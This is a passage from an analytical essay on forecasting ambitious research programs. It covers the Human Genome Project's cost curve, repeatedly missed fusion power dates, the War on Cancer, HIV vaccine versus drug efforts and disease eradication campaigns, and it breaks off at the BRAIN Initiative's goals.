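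## The Human Genome Project and its falling costs

The Human Genome Project is useful here mainly because its managers measured their costs as the work progressed. By 1998 an outsider could have used those costs to forecast quite accurately when the project would finish. Because the project is another famous success, adding it to the previous five programs would reveal little about how often such programs succeed.

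### The plan of 1990

The project's main goal was to sequence human DNA, which means finding the order of its roughly 3 billion bases, the chemical letters A, C, G and T. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy (DOE), which ran the American effort, published their plan as *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (1990). They expected to need about $200 million a year for about 15 years. By 1990, researchers had sequenced only about 5 million bases of human DNA, in scattered pieces, the longest of which was 67,000 bases. The largest complete genome published so far was a virus's, with 170,000 bases.

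Sequencing a finished base, one whose accuracy a laboratory had adequately confirmed, cost $2 to $5. At $3 a base, the human sequence would have cost $9 billion, or 45 years of the project's entire budget. NIH and DOE therefore decided not to consider sequencing even one whole human chromosome until the price fell below 50 cents a base. At 50 cents, the full sequence would cost $1.5 billion. For the first five years they would concentrate on maps, smaller genomes and better technology. They admitted it was "by no means certain" that improving existing methods would lower the price enough, so they funded new ones as well. The sequence could contain no more than one error in 10,000 bases.

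Many biologists doubted the plan. *Unsung Contributors to the Human Genome Project* (Guyer, Wetterstrand and Peterson) reports that some critics thought the work could not be done in the proposed time or at the proposed price, while others expected the result to have little scientific value.

In April 2003 the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), the part of NIH that led the Human Genome Project, announced that the project was complete. According to NHGRI's *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003), the sequence met the accuracy standard, and the project finished two and a half years early. It cost $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, compared with the $3 billion Congress had expected. That would put it among the 8 percent of large projects that meet both budget and schedule, though NHGRI acknowledges in a later fact sheet, *Human Genome Project*, that precise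 accounting was difficult across so many funders.

How the project performed against its budget also depends on which estimate is used. Wetterstrand and LoTempio, in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, trace the first estimate to a University of California proposal and a 1985 workshop, when people expected the work to cost about $100 million and take ten to twenty years. The project cost 27 times as much. The later estimate is the fairer test because the government acted on it, but the earlier one is relevant to forecasters judging a moonshot by its first cost estimate.

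### Why the method could be scaled up

Scientists had known how to sequence DNA since the 1970s. In the Sanger method, which the project used throughout, a laboratory makes many partial copies of a piece of DNA, each of which stops at a particular letter. It then sorts the copies by length and reads off the last letter of each. One run of this procedure, called a read, covered about 500 bases. Because the reads came from random places, laboratories read each part of the genome about six times on average, and computers matched the overlaps to put the pieces in order. The whole genome therefore needed about

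3 billion × 6 / 500 = 36 million reads.

Nearly all these reads involved the same work, so a laboratory with twice as many machines could do about twice as much. In 1990 one person using the best equipment could finish about 2,000 bases a day from prepared DNA. At 250 working days a year, 400 such people would have taken 15 years to produce 3 billion bases. The work would have been expensive and tedious, but nobody had to discover a new principle to do it. The Japanese and American computing programs of the 1980s had no such method to scale up.

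The project's researchers also practised on smaller genomes. With partners, they finished sequencing the genomes of baker's yeast (about 12 million bases) in 1996 and a nematode worm (about 97 million) in 1998. *Contemplating the End of the Beginning* describes these genomes as critical stepping stones. The human genome was about thirty times the size of the worm's, a big increase but a much smaller one than from a virus's genome to a human's.

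Numerical goals helped managers notice when a method was too slow. One early goal was a map of human genetic markers about a million bases apart. By 1991 people were asking whether the usual type of marker would ever produce it. Guyer and colleagues report that most laboratories soon switched to a new type that was easier to use, and that the resulting map had its markers closer together than the goal required. NIH then reduced its funding for genetic mapping and encouraged the same scientists to move to the next stage.

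Some targets slipped. In 1993, Collins and Galas reported in *A New Five-Year Plan for the U.S. Human Genome Project* that the price of sequencing might reach 50 cents per base by 1996, as planned, but that laboratories were far too slow to sequence the whole genome. The project had received $170.6 million that year, while its planners had projected a need for $218.9 million. Collins and Galas set a target of 50 million bases a year by 1998, and in October 1998 laboratories worldwide could sequence about 90 million a year.

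### Forecasting the finish

At that point the project had finished about 180 million bases of the human sequence, or 6 percent, and a base cost about 50 cents. If the 1990 price was $3, it had fallen by a factor of six in eight and a half years, halving about every 3.3 years. A planner who expected this to continue could have written

price after *t* years = $0.50 × 2^(−*t*/3.3).

Suppose the planner also assumed that laboratories would spend $200 million a year on sequencing.

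| Year from October | Average price per base | Bases finished that year | Total finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–99 | 45 cents | 440 million | 620 million |
| 1999–2000 | 36 cents | 550 million | 1,170 million |
| 2000–01 | 30 cents | 680 million | 1,850 million |
| 2001–02 | 24 cents | 830 million | 2,680 million |
| 2002–03 | 19 cents | 1,030 million | 3,710 million |

The forecast total passes 3 billion bases in early 2003, and the actual project finished that April. Assuming a 1990 price of $2 per base moves the forecast only to mid-2003, and assuming $5 moves it only to autumn 2002. Even if the price had stayed at 50 cents, spending $200 million a year would have completed the sequence in late 2005, the original deadline.

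The forecast was partly lucky, because two errors roughly cancelled out. Laboratories didn't yet have the capacity to spend $200 million on sequencing in the first year, but the price then fell faster than the trend, to under 9 cents. Guyer and colleagues describe the total fall as at least five orders of magnitude, which doesn't fit the 1990 plan, because a fall from $2 or $5 to 9 cents is a factor of between 22 and 56.

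The same calculation would have been much less useful in 1990, when the project's success depended on a large price cut that had not yet happened. A forecaster then would have needed a base rate, but by 1998 the project's own prices were better evidence than any reference class.

### The race with Celera

In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and his backers announced a company, later named Celera, that planned to produce a version of the human genome four years before the public project's deadline. Celera would break up the whole genome and use computers to reassemble it, instead of mapping large pieces first. The Scientist's *Human Genome Project Deadline Moves Up Two Years, to 2003* reports that scientists in the public project insisted the company was no challenge to them and predicted that its version would be a rough draft full of gaps. They then announced their own draft, due at about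 the same time as Celera's.

The project's leaders later moved the deadline for the working draft forward again, from December 2001 to spring 2000. The Scientist's *Genome Project Moves Up Deadline for 'Working Draft'* mentions the private competition, while Francis Collins, NHGRI's director, pointed to economies of scale in a pilot project that had just ended. Both probably influenced the decision. The public and private projects announced their drafts together at the White House in June 2000.

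Celera's entry reduces the credit the public project deserves for the draft. Suppose, as a guess, that Celera alone had a 70 percent chance of producing a usable draft by the end of 2001, and that the chance was 95 percent with both groups working. The public project's work after 1998 would then deserve 25 percentage points of credit. The project deserves much more credit for finishing the sequence and releasing it for free, because Celera meant to sell access to its data and had little reason to pay for years of filling gaps. If Celera alone had a 10 percent chance of producing a free, finished sequence by 2003, and the public project raised that chance to 85 percent, the project would deserve 75 points.

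Celera also benefited from eight years of public spending on maps and methods, and it used the public project's data in its own assembly. Comparing the two groups' costs is therefore misleading. According to *The Human Genome Project Aims for 2003*, the public project also paid for much more than the human sequence.

The arrival of a private competitor is good evidence that the remaining work depends mostly on funding, so forecasters should raise their estimate of the chance that somebody will succeed. Funders should also ask whether the public program is still needed and, if so, for which part of the result.

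### What was missing in 2003

NHGRI announced in 2003 that the project had achieved all its goals, but the sequence covered only 92 percent of the genome and had almost 400 gaps. Most of the missing DNA was highly repetitive, so a computer could not tell where each short read belonged. Another group, the Telomere-to-Telomere consortium, announced in March 2022 that it had filled the gaps.

The 1990 plan promised "the complete sequence of human DNA". By 1998 the planners were using "complete" to describe a sequence of only the DNA that laboratories could then copy and read reliably. They changed the meaning before they knew the result, and the missing regions seemed to contain very few genes, so most people would still call the project a success. But a strict scorer would date that success to 2022, 32 years after the project began, and would record a failure if the limit were twenty years.

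The gaps also show how a forecast from unit costs can go wrong. The price of 9 cents per base applied only to DNA that the existing machines could handle. At that price, the missing 8 percent, about 240 million bases, would have cost about $22 million. But NHGRI said in 2003 that closing the gaps would take individual research projects and new technologies, and the work took another nineteen years.

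Medical benefits are harder to score. NIH and DOE had written that the project would help doctors "eventually treat" many of more than 4,000 genetic diseases. According to Dawn's *Human genome mapping completed* (2003), the six governments behind the project said in April 2003 that it would allow revolutionary progress in biomedical science and human well-being. Neither statement gave a date or a measure. Researchers did use the data, and the number of known disease genes rose from under 100 in 1990 to more than 1,400 in 2003.

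Treatments came much more slowly. In 2020 The Economist headlined an article "Genomics Took a Long Time to Fulfil Its Promise". Knowing a disease's cause is often only the first step toward treating it. Scientists had known the molecular cause of sickle-cell disease since the 1950s, but regulators first approved a gene-editing treatment for it in 2023. Of the four tests of success, the project passed those of time and use, and passed the technical one by its revised definition, but it made only slow progress on its medical purpose.

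### The unit-of-progress test

The genome project suggests asking whether any new program has a unit of progress whose measured cost is falling, and whether enough of those units would achieve the goal.

When NHGRI announced the end of the project, its aims for the years ahead included sequencing any person's genome for less than $1,000. This aim passes the test because the unit is again a base, and enough bases make a genome. NHGRI's estimates of the cost of sequencing a human-sized genome start at about $95 million in 2001 and first fell below $1,000 in November 2019.

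Even so, nobody could have forecast that date well. From September 2001 to October 2007 the cost halved about every 20 months, and that trend would have put the $1,000 genome in 2028. Then laboratories adopted a new kind of machine, and from January 2008 to October 2011 the cost halved about every five months. The faster trend would have put the $1,000 genome in early 2013. Passing the test makes success much more likely, but the forecast date can still be wrong by most of a decade.

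NHGRI's *Cost Categories* excludes the development of new technology, quality control and most of the later analysis from the published prices. The first human genome also made later ones much cheaper, because laboratories could compare each new genome with an existing one. The estimates have depended on this comparison since 2008, which is why Wetterstrand and LoTempio call the $1,000 genome "the $1000 alignment".

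Another of NHGRI's aims in 2003, to find new methods for detecting disease early, fails the test. A planner could count the genes linked to disease and work out the cost of finding each one, which has surely fallen. But finding any number of these genes would not provide a method of early detection, because many diseases also depend on a person's surroundings, and a gene may show that someone is at risk without showing whether the disease has begun. Japan's Fifth Generation project had the same problem when it used inferences per second as a measure of progress.

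A program that fails the test may still succeed, as the Manhattan Project did even though its scientists had to invent implosion. But a forecaster can't calculate such a program's finishing date from its costs and has to rely more on base rates. Some programs pass only in part. The cost of mapping each neuron in a brain can be measured, for example, but a map of every neuron would still not be a working emulation.

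## Fusion energy and its missed dates

Fusion research also has a measure of progress, which physicists have tracked since the 1950s. The best results rose by a factor of almost 900,000 between 1957 and 1995, but no one could use them to reliably predict when the first power plant would be built.

### What a fusion plant has to do

Most designs fuse deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, into helium and a neutron. Nuclei repel each other, so the fuel must be hot enough for them to collide hard. It must also be dense enough for them to collide often, and hold its heat long enough for fusion to release as much energy as it took to heat the fuel. John Lawson, a British engineer, worked out these conditions in 1955. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, calculate that below about 50 million degrees Celsius this fuel radiates heat faster than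 its own fusion can replace it, whatever its density.

Physicists often multiply temperature, density and confinement time to get a single number, the triple product. Density and time can make up for each other, but neither can make up for fuel that is too cold. A tokamak, a doughnut-shaped machine, uses magnets to hold fuel hundreds of thousands of times thinner than air, and the fuel has to keep its heat for roughly a second. The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California uses lasers to crush a pellet of fuel, which then burns for about a tenth of a billionth of a second.

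News reports use "net energy" for several achievements. Fuel gain is the fusion energy divided by the heat the fuel absorbed. Scientific gain, which experimenters usually report, is the fusion energy divided by all the heat or laser light that reached the fuel or its target. Neither figure includes the electricity wasted in making the heat or light. Engineering gain is the electricity a plant sells divided by the electricity it uses to run itself.

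Suppose a plant's heating systems deliver half of their electricity to the fuel as heat, and its turbines turn 40 percent of all the heat into electricity. For every megawatt of heating, the plant uses 2 megawatts of electricity. If the scientific gain is *Q*, the turbines give back

0.4 × (*Q* + 1) megawatts.

At a gain of 1, the plant gets back 0.8 of the 2 megawatts it used. It breaks even at a gain of 4, and at a gain of 20 it has 6.4 megawatts left to sell. These efficiencies are only illustrative, but Wurzel and Hsu also think practical power will probably need a gain of about 20 with magnets and about 100 with lasers.

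Producing competitive electricity is harder still. A fusion plant has to run most of the year, make its own tritium from lithium, survive years of neutron bombardment, and do all this for less than the price of electricity from other sources.

### Seventy years of forecasts

In October 1955 Scientific American reported that Homi Bhabha, the president of a conference on atomic energy in Geneva, expected people to be able to derive energy from controlled fusion within 20 years. Amasa Bishop, who directed the American program in the 1950s, hoped for a "full-scale, power-producing thermonuclear device" within "the next decade or two", according to ITER's *When fusion was almost there*. A February 1968 article, reprinted in Science News' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy*, had the heading "Power within 30 years".

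Bishop's forecast and the 1968 one clearly failed. Bhabha's is harder to score, because he didn't say how much energy he meant. If he meant more energy than the fuel target received, it happened in 2022, 47 years late.

The American plan of 1976 was more careful. *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan*, from ERDA, the federal energy research agency of the time, described five levels of effort, called Logics, and gave a date for each.

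| Logic | Level of effort | Demonstration plant opens | Cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Basic research at an arbitrary level | Perhaps never | Not stated |
| II | Moderate, with new projects waiting for money | 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| III | Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV | Accelerated | 1993 | $14.8 billion |
| V | Maximum effective effort | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

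Up to Logic IV, faster programs cost slightly less, because slower ones have to pay their laboratories for more years. Under Logic III, which the planners treated as their main case, annual spending would have risen from $159 million in 1976 to $755 million in 1982.

Congress never paid for a program on that scale. By 1985 the Department of Energy had stopped planning around its goal of a working reactor by 2000, because the energy crisis behind that goal had become less urgent. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* reports that for fiscal 1996 Congress appropriated 40 percent less than the department had requested and told the department to concentrate on fusion and plasma science.

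A forecast that depends on funding can't fail if the funding never arrives. Nobody can say whether Logic III would have produced a plant in 1998. The only Logic that resembles what happened is the first, and "perhaps never" is a forecast that no event could contradict. But a reader in 1976 who wanted to know when fusion power would arrive needed the chance of the funding as well:

P(plant by 1998) ≈ P(money continues) × P(plant by 1998, given the money).

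Suppose the planners had a 60 percent chance of success with full funding, and there was a 95 percent chance each year that Congress would keep providing it. The chance of full funding for twenty years would be 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent, and the chance of a plant on time would be about 22 percent. Someone who remembered the date but forgot that it depended on funding would have been far too confident. The forecast that has held up best is from GAO (1979), which told Congress that nobody knew when fusion would become commercial and that it would not solve the country's near-term or mid-term energy problems.

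More than 30 countries are building ITER, a very large tokamak, in southern France. It has had firmer support, but its dates have moved too.

| Schedule adopted | First plasma | Years away | Deuterium–tritium operation | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | 10 | – | – |
| 2010 | 2019 | 9 | 2027 | 17 |
| 2016 | 2025 | 9 | 2035 | 19 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 10 | 2039 | 15 |

Between 2010 and 2024, the expected wait before ITER operates with its real fuel fell by only two years. Comparing the dates for first plasma is a little unfair to ITER, because the 2024 schedule replaced a brief early test with a longer research phase on a more complete machine. ITER is an experiment that is meant to come before a demonstration plant, and it will not generate electricity.

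Forecasts across the whole field show a similar drift. Takeda (2023) reviewed published estimates and found that scientists were optimistic until the 1980s, grew pessimistic in the 1990s and 2000s, and then recovered. At the low point, in 2006, they put a demonstration 29.2 years away. Takeda told Gizmodo that the expected wait had fallen from 28.3 years to 17.8 over two decades, and called this progress. It is, but if twenty years pass and the wait shrinks by only 10.5, the expected date has still slipped by nearly ten years. (Takeda is also chief strategist at a fusion company.)

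In *Fusion power's future*, Turchi (2022) recalls from 60 years in the field that when fusion programs were 10 years old, a reactor was expected in 10 years, and when they were 20 years old, it was expected in 20. A simple formula for updating after years without success would give roughly the same estimates.

### Fast progress, then thirty years without a record

Meanwhile, the experiments improved greatly. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) collects published results from every major type of machine. The table gives some of the best tokamak results and the projection for ITER, in units of 10¹⁶ keV·s/m³.

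| Year | Machine | Triple product | Average time to double since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | T-3 (Soviet Union) | 2 | – |
| 1984 | Alcator C (United States) | 12,000 | 14 months |
| 1995 | TFTR (United States) | 79,000 | 4 years |
| 2039 | ITER, projected | 740,000 | 14 years |

TFTR still holds the tokamak record. A forecaster in 1984 who extended the trend of the previous fifteen years would have expected a tokamak to reach ITER's projected figure in 1991.

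The triple product was also an imperfect guide to scientific gain. TFTR's gain was only 0.16 in the shot that set its triple-product record, because much of that record came from fuel far hotter than a plant would need. JET, a European tokamak in England, reached a gain of 0.63 in 1997 without breaking the triple-product record. In 2021 and 2023 JET released more fusion energy in one shot than any experiment before it, but its gain in those shots was below 0.4 because its scientists were practising long pulses for ITER, not trying for a record gain. Someone who tracked only the triple product or only the gain would have thought the field had stopped making progress.

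Laser experiments then achieved higher gains than tokamaks. NIF's gain was about 0.01 in 2013 and 0.69 in August 2021. In December 2022 it produced 3.1 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.0 megajoules of laser light, a gain of 1.5 and the first above 1 in a controlled experiment. In April 2025 it reached 8.6 megajoules and a gain of 4.13, the best result in the compilation.

But NIF's lasers are very inefficient. EnergyNow (2023) puts the energy needed to produce the beam in 2022 at about 300 megajoules. If that figure still held in 2025, the best shot released about 3 percent as much energy as the facility used. Turbines could have converted the released energy into electricity equal to about 1 percent of what the facility used.

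### The promises now coming due

No fusion experiment has produced more electricity than it used. MindLounge's *Why there's a fusion 'breakthrough' every year, but still no power plant* (2026) reports two announcements from October 2026 and concludes that neither means a power plant will arrive within a few years. One came from the Canadian company General Fusion, which claimed a "world first" after heating plasma past 1 keV, or about 12 million degrees. An American tokamak had passed that temperature by 1976, and a power plant would need plasma roughly ten times hotter. The result may still matter for General Fusion's own design, which compresses plasma and which the company hopes will be simpler than a tokamak.

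Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a company that grew out of MIT, is building a small tokamak called SPARC with unusually strong magnets. *Nem elég az atom, már a Nap energiája is kell* (2026), an article in the Hungarian newspaper Világgazdaság, reports that the aim is for SPARC to produce, by 2027, more energy than it needs to operate, which would be a whole-plant gain. Shankland's post on the company's blog, *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (2026), makes the more modest claim that SPARC should be the second machine to pass a gain of 1. NIF was the first, so Shankland evidently means scientific gain. According to Wurzel and Hsu, SPARC's schedule has slipped since 2022.

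Helion, another American company, has made a stronger promise. In 2023 it agreed to supply Microsoft with at least 50 megawatts from 2028, under a contract that Világgazdaság describes as binding, with financial penalties if Helion is late. Helion began building the plant in Washington State in 2025, and TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (September 2026) still gave 2028 as the company's plan. The promise would be easy to score because it specifies a product, customer, quantity and date. Keeping it would require Helion to go from experiments to a working power station in one step, which nobody in the field has done.

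Private fusion companies raised more money in the twelve months to July 2026 than in any earlier year, bringing the total since 2021 to $14.24 billion, according to Power Technology's *Nuclear fusion industry attracts record annual funding of $4.48bn* (2026). *Fusion investments surge 69 percent as first company goes public* (Marshall, 2026) adds that the technology is still unproven at commercial scale. About 71 percent of the industry expects to supply commercial amounts of electricity in the 2030s, though people who work at fusion companies have a strong incentive to say so.

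### Money, physics or a growing goal

Many fusion researchers blame the delays on too little money, and their best evidence is the 1976 plan, which warned that low funding might mean no plant at all. Prices have risen about fivefold since 1978, so the plan's Logic III would cost around $75 billion today. That is five times what private investors have provided in the boom since 2021.

A lack of money can't fully explain the missed dates. ERDA estimated that the United States accounted for only about a third of the world's fusion effort, measured in staff time, and no other country built a fusion power plant either. Governments have backed ITER for twenty years, and it is still late.

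The case that physicists underestimated the problem rests on machines that governments did pay for. TFTR's designers hoped for a gain of about 1, but its best was 0.28. NIF's laboratory had planned to achieve ignition by 2012, but in 2013 its gain was about a hundredth of what ignition required. The lasers worked, but the pellets didn't compress as the computer models had predicted, and physicists spent most of another decade finding out why. The 1976 planners also expected that a magnetic mirror, a rival to the tokamak, might power a demonstration plant by 2004. The best mirror result in Wurzel and Hsu's collection dates from 2007, and its triple product is about 1/600 of TFTR's.

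The planners tried to allow for setbacks by giving two dates for a tokamak plant under Logic III, 1995 if the physics and engineering went well and 2005 if they went badly. They also listed a case in which poor results would force them to stop and reassess, but they gave it no date, so their ten-year range left out the worst outcomes.

A third explanation, that the goal grew from an experiment into a power plant, is only partly right. Wurzel and Hsu do treat a plant's economics and social acceptance as equal in importance to its energy gain. Jacobs, in *After 70 years of false starts, fusion energy is finally gaining momentum*, calls materials that can withstand the neutrons the most intractable obstacle, and a high gain does nothing to solve it. But Bishop was already discussing a full-scale power device in the 1950s, and the official goal in 1976 was a commercial power station. Of the 21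 "program elements" that ERDA said a demonstration plant would need, 17 were engineering or economics. In the 1990s Congress narrowed the goal by turning the program towards science. The ultimate goal stayed much the same, while press coverage concentrated on the progress that physicists could measure.

Underfunding is probably the main reason nothing like the 1976 plan was built. The fully funded machines fell short or ran late because of physics, and their record is stronger evidence because nobody has to guess what would have happened with more money. Forecasters should therefore doubt any plan that treats funding as the only possible cause of delay.

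### Scoring a program that never finishes

Fusion research has advanced for about seventy years without selling any electricity, so a single verdict of success or failure would hide most of its history. It took about that long to pass one technical test, a scientific gain above 1, and it hasn't yet passed the tests of whole-plant gain or competitive power. Every unconditional date for a power plant that has come due was wrong. Under the rule that a program must reach its original goal within twenty years, fusion is a failure, and it would remain one even if Helion delivered power on time in 2028.

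An estimate of the chance that fusion power ever arrives should treat fusion as unresolved rather than failed. The method that AI Impacts used for open conjectures would do this by recording about seventy years of effort with no plant so far. The American, Soviet, European and Japanese programs shouldn't count as four separate cases, since they faced the same physics and shared their results. The chance of success has also changed over time. A plant was almost impossible in 1960, and it is much more plausible now that a laboratory has produced a gain of 4.

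The genome project's costs gave a good forecast because every base took the same kind of work, and enough bases made a genome. Laboratories can't raise the triple product bit by bit in the same way. The trend of the 1970s came from small machines that they could replace every few years, but after the 1980s each large step needed a new machine that took a decade or more to fund and build. Even if a tokamak reached ITER's figure tomorrow, engineers would still have to make tritium, protect the walls and bring down the price, none of which the triple product measures.

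## Medical campaigns from the War on Cancer to the BRAIN Initiative

Large medical campaigns are a useful comparison for moonshots whose central problem researchers only partly understand, such as emulating a person's brain. In 1971, scientists didn't yet know what made a cell cancerous, so nobody could have specified the conditions for curing cancer, whereas fusion physicists have known since 1955 what conditions their fuel must meet.

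### The War on Cancer

In December 1969 a lobbying group called the Citizens Committee for the Conquest of Cancer bought full-page newspaper advertisements headed "Mr. Nixon: You can cure cancer." The group proposed conquering the disease by 1976, the country's 200th birthday. It quoted Sidney Farber, a pioneer of chemotherapy, who thought a cure was very close and lacked only will, money and the kind of planning that had put a man on the Moon. But according to the group's own figures, drugs could cure only 4 of about 200 types of cancer and produce temporary remissions in another 17.

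In his 1971 State of the Union address, President Nixon asked for an extra $100 million for cancer research and for the kind of effort that "split the atom and took man to the moon" (quoted in CancerQuest's *Nixon Declares War on Cancer*). That December he signed the National Cancer Act, which made $1.59 billion available over three years. The National Library of Medicine's *Cancer Wars* reports that many scientists thought the campaigners were promising too much. Sol Spiegelman, who directed Columbia University's cancer institute, compared an all-out effort to attempting a Moon landing "without knowing Newton's laws of gravity". He had a good case, since researchers did not identify a specific mutation that turns a normal human gene into a cancer-causing one until 1982.

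The 1976 target date passed without a cure for cancer. In 2003 Andrew von Eschenbach, then director of the National Cancer Institute (NCI), set a new goal of eliminating suffering and death from cancer by 2015. The Cancer Letter (2006) collected his statements about the goal. About 596,000 Americans died of cancer in 2015.

The statistician John Bailar, writing with Elaine Smith (Bailar 1986), judged the campaign by the age-adjusted cancer death rate, which removes the effect of an ageing population. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Accuracy of Critical Report Questioned*, the rate had risen from 170.2 per 100,000 people in 1962 to 185.1 in 1982. Bailar and Smith concluded that the country was losing the war and should shift research from treatment to prevention. Peter Greenwald of the NCI replied that a single statistic could not sum up progress in research, prevention, screening and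 treatment.

Bailar repeated the exercise eleven years later with Heather Gornik in *Cancer Undefeated* (1997). They found that the death rate in 1994 was still 6 percent higher than in 1970, although it had begun to fall after 1991. They called the effect of new treatments on deaths "largely disappointing". The War on Cancer clearly failed under the rule that a program has twenty years to reach its original goal.

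The War on Cancer's record looks better now. The cancer death rate fell 34 percent between 1991 and 2023, according to *Cancer statistics, 2026*, the American Cancer Society's annual report (Siegel, Kratzer and colleagues, 2026). Together with Bailar's figures, that implies a rate nearly 30 percent below the 1970 level, though the two sources adjust for age differently. The share of patients who survive at least five years, compared with similar people without cancer, rose from 49 percent in the mid-1970s to 70 percent. Siegel and colleagues consider death rates a better measure of progress. If a scan finds a tumour three years earlier and the patient still dies on the same day, recorded survival rises by three years with no benefit to the patient.

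### Smoking, screening and treatment

Siegel and colleagues estimate that 4.8 million more Americans would have died of cancer if death rates had stayed at their peak. A forecaster has to know why the rates fell before crediting a research program with preventing any of those deaths.

*Estimation of Cancer Deaths Averted From Prevention, Screening, and Treatment Efforts, 1975-2020*, by Goddard, Castle and their colleagues, uses computer models to estimate how many deaths from five common cancers each kind of effort averted. It compares actual deaths with those in a modelled world that had made no advances in prevention, screening or treatment. Siegel and colleagues used a different baseline, so this estimate for five cancers can be higher than theirs for all cancers. The table uses the breakdown in NIH's *In five cancer types, prevention and screening have been major contributors to saving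 lives* (2024), and its last row adds up the rounded figures.

| Cancer | Deaths averted, 1975–2020 | Less smoking | Screening | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 3,450,000 | 98% | – | 2% |
| Breast | 1,000,000 | – | 25% | 75% |
| Colorectal | 940,000 | – | 79% | 21% |
| Prostate | 360,000 | – | 56% | 44% |
| Cervical | 160,000 | – | 100% | – |
| All five | 5.9 million | 57% | 23% | 20% |

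The 1971 Act deserves little of the credit for the fall in smoking. Scientists had linked cigarettes to lung cancer by the 1950s, and the Surgeon General's warning came in 1964. Doctors were also using the Pap test for cervical cancer before the Act. The Act deserves more credit for treatments, but some would have arrived without it. Tamoxifen, one of the most important breast cancer drugs, came from a British company. If the Act gets all the credit for treatment and half the credit for screening, which is generous, it accounts for just under a third of the deaths averted.

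That share might be higher for other cancers. The five in the table cause less than half of all cancer deaths, and they exclude some diseases for which drugs have helped most. Five-year survival for chronic myeloid leukaemia, for example, rose from 22 percent in the mid-1970s to 70 percent. Treatment has also improved recently. Goddard and Castle write that lung cancer treatment before 2014 mostly eased symptoms and did little to prolong life. Siegel and colleagues cite an estimate that better survival at each stage of disease prevented nearly 174,000 deaths between 2010 and 2019, a period in which about 5.9 million Americans died of cancer.

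Smoking also complicates Bailar's verdict. Cancer deaths rose for most of the twentieth century largely because of lung cancer in men, so in 1986 the death rate made the research program look worse than it was. Now that fewer people smoke, the death rate makes the program look better than it is.

In 2022 President Biden set a target of cutting the cancer death rate by at least half within 25 years. The rate has fallen by about 1.5 percent a year since 2001. At that pace, it would fall by 31 percent in 25 years. Halving it in that time would require a fall of about 2.7 percent a year.

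### A vaccine and a treatment for the same virus

On 23 April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the US health secretary, announced that government scientists had found the probable cause of AIDS, the virus now called HIV. She said, "We hope to have such a vaccine ready for testing in about two years." Her statement is attached to a letter from McGinnis (1984), a health official. *Background on AIDS Virus* (1984), a government paper issued that day, made a firmer prediction that a vaccine "should be ready for clinical testing" within two years.

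People often remember this forecast as a promise of a finished vaccine. Taken literally, it was only about a year off, because the first American trial began in 1987. But forty-two years after the announcement, there is still no HIV vaccine. The best trial result came from Thailand in 2009, when a vaccine reduced infections by about 31 percent, too little for regulators to approve it. Researchers stopped other large trials in 2020, 2021 and 2023 because the vaccines weren't working.

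Heckler later called the two-year figure "totally incorrect". In remarks on a National History Day website, she said that the estimate came from Robert Gallo, the NCI scientist who led the research, and that nobody then knew how much trouble the virus's replication would cause. Vaccine makers usually try to copy the immune response of people who recover from a disease. Almost nobody clears HIV without help, so vaccine makers had no successful response to copy. The virus also changes its outer proteins quickly, and soon after infection it hides copies of its genes in long-lived cells.

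Heckler gave no date for a treatment, but that effort succeeded. The first drug, AZT, reached patients in 1987, although the virus soon became resistant to it. A rough calculation shows why one drug failed and three worked. An untreated patient produces around 10 billion virus particles a day, and the virus miscopies any given letter of its genes about once in 30,000 copies. If one particular error makes the virus resistant to a drug, the patient produces

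10 billion / 30,000 ≈ 330,000

resistant particles a day. If the patient takes three drugs, and the virus needs a different error to resist each one, the number is

10 billion / 30,000³ ≈ 0.0004 a day,

or about one particle every seven years. Resistance is more complicated in practice, but doctors who prescribed three drugs together from 1996 could keep the virus suppressed. The American death rate from HIV fell by 47 percent between 1996 and 1997.

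Drug researchers could make progress with only a partial understanding of HIV. Once they could grow the virus, they could identify the enzymes it needs, test chemicals against those enzymes in a dish, and see within weeks whether a drug reduced the virus in a patient's blood. Vaccine researchers had to wait years for enough volunteers to become infected, and a failed trial often left them unsure what to try next. Knowing the cause of AIDS was nearly enough to develop a treatment but far from enough to develop a vaccine, so a forecaster in 1984 should have given the two efforts separate probabilities.

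A drug now does part of what the HIV vaccine was meant to do. In a trial reported in 2024, none of the 2,134 young women who received lenacapavir injections twice a year caught HIV. Researchers still have no vaccine, but after forty years they have another reliable way to prevent infection, so whether the effort has succeeded depends on how its goal is defined.

### Smallpox eradication

The campaigners of 1969 hoped to make cancer as rare in America as smallpox, diphtheria and polio, but doctors already had vaccines against all three of those diseases.

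The World Health Organization began its intensified campaign against smallpox in 1967, aiming to eradicate the disease within ten years. Edward Jenner had tested the first smallpox vaccine in 1796, and many countries had already eliminated the disease through vaccination. By 1967 the vaccine came in a freeze-dried form that survived tropical heat, and health workers could give it with a simple forked needle. The virus infected only people and caused an obvious rash, so workers could find each outbreak and vaccinate everyone around it. They still had to work in poor and sometimes war-torn countries. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, about ten months after the target date.

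A working tool does not guarantee eradication, however. International campaigns have tried to eradicate at least seven human diseases: hookworm, yellow fever, yaws, malaria, smallpox, polio and Guinea worm. Each campaign began with some way to stop the disease from spreading, but only smallpox is gone, a success rate of 14 percent. Smallpox is therefore another famous success from a class in which most attempts have missed their goal. The polio campaign began in 1988 with good vaccines, aimed to finish by 2000, and is still running. Polio and Guinea worm cases have fallen by more than 99 percent, so those two campaigns may yet succeed and have already prevented a great deal of suffering. The malaria campaign ended in 1969, after mosquitoes had become resistant to insecticides and many governments had lost interest.

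### The BRAIN Initiative

President Obama announced the BRAIN Initiative in April 2013. Its name stands for Brain Research through Advancing Innovative Neurotechnologies, and its main aim was to give scientists better tools. In 2014 advisers to NIH set out seven goals:

- identify the brain's types of cell
- map its circuits at several scales
- record the activity of many neurons at once
- switch neurons on and off to test what they do
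- develop theories and methods of analysis
- study the human brain with new devices
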